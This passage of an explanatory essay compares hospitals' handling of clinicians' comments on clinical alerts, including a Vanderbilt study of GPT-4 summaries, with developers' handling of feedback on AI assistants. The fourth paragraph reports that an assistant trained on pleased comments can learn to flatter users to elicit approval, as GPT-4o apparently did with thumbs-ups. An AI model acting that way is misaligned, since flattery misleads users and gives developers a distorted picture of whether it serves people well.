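Several of the hospitals' methods would also work for an AI assistant. Developers can read users' comments instead of counting them, check complaints against the record of what happened, and interview users when they can't explain a change in the logs. If there are too many comments to read, a language model can summarise them. Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year. Five experts compared GPT-4's summaries of the comments on eight alerts with summaries by two physicians. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated GPT-4's summaries 3.4 for completeness and the physicians' 2.7, and gave both the same score for accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the summaries led to better alerts.

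Hospital staff can check a complaint about an alert against the rule's stated condition. If an alert for low potassium fires when the patient's chart shows a normal value of 4.3, a single comment is enough to prove a fault. A developer has no such test for "this sounds too formal" and needs to find out whether other users agree.

Complaints about alerts are also easier to combine than complaints about an assistant's replies. Vanderbilt had an average of 239 comments per alert, and all the comments on an alert were about the same rule. An assistant writes a different reply each time, so a person or a language model has to decide which complaints concern the same fault, and a language model can make mistakes.

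Repairs to a rule are also more predictable than training. When staff excluded eye drops from the cyclosporine rule, they could be confident that the beta-blocker alert would stay the same. Training can change behaviour beyond the case being corrected. For example, training on "make it vegan" can change recipes for people who never asked for that. After each round of training, a developer therefore has to test behaviour that nobody complained about.

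The most important difference is that a fixed rule doesn't change in response to clinicians' reactions. If doctors praise an alert for being reassuring, it won't become more reassuring unless somebody rewrites it. An assistant trained directly on pleased comments can learn to elicit more of them, as GPT-4o seems to have done with thumbs-ups. Having staff investigate comments before any training would reduce the pressure to please users, but it would be slow, and the staff could still mistake flattery for good service.

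However, the hospitals' experience applies directly to the parts of an assistant that are fixed rules, such as how many seconds without typing count as a pause. If writers keep choosing "bad moment" and the log shows they were rereading the paragraph when the box appeared, a programmer can lengthen the wait or make the assistant hold its suggestions while the writer scrolls. Neither change involves training, so neither can teach the assistant to flatter people.
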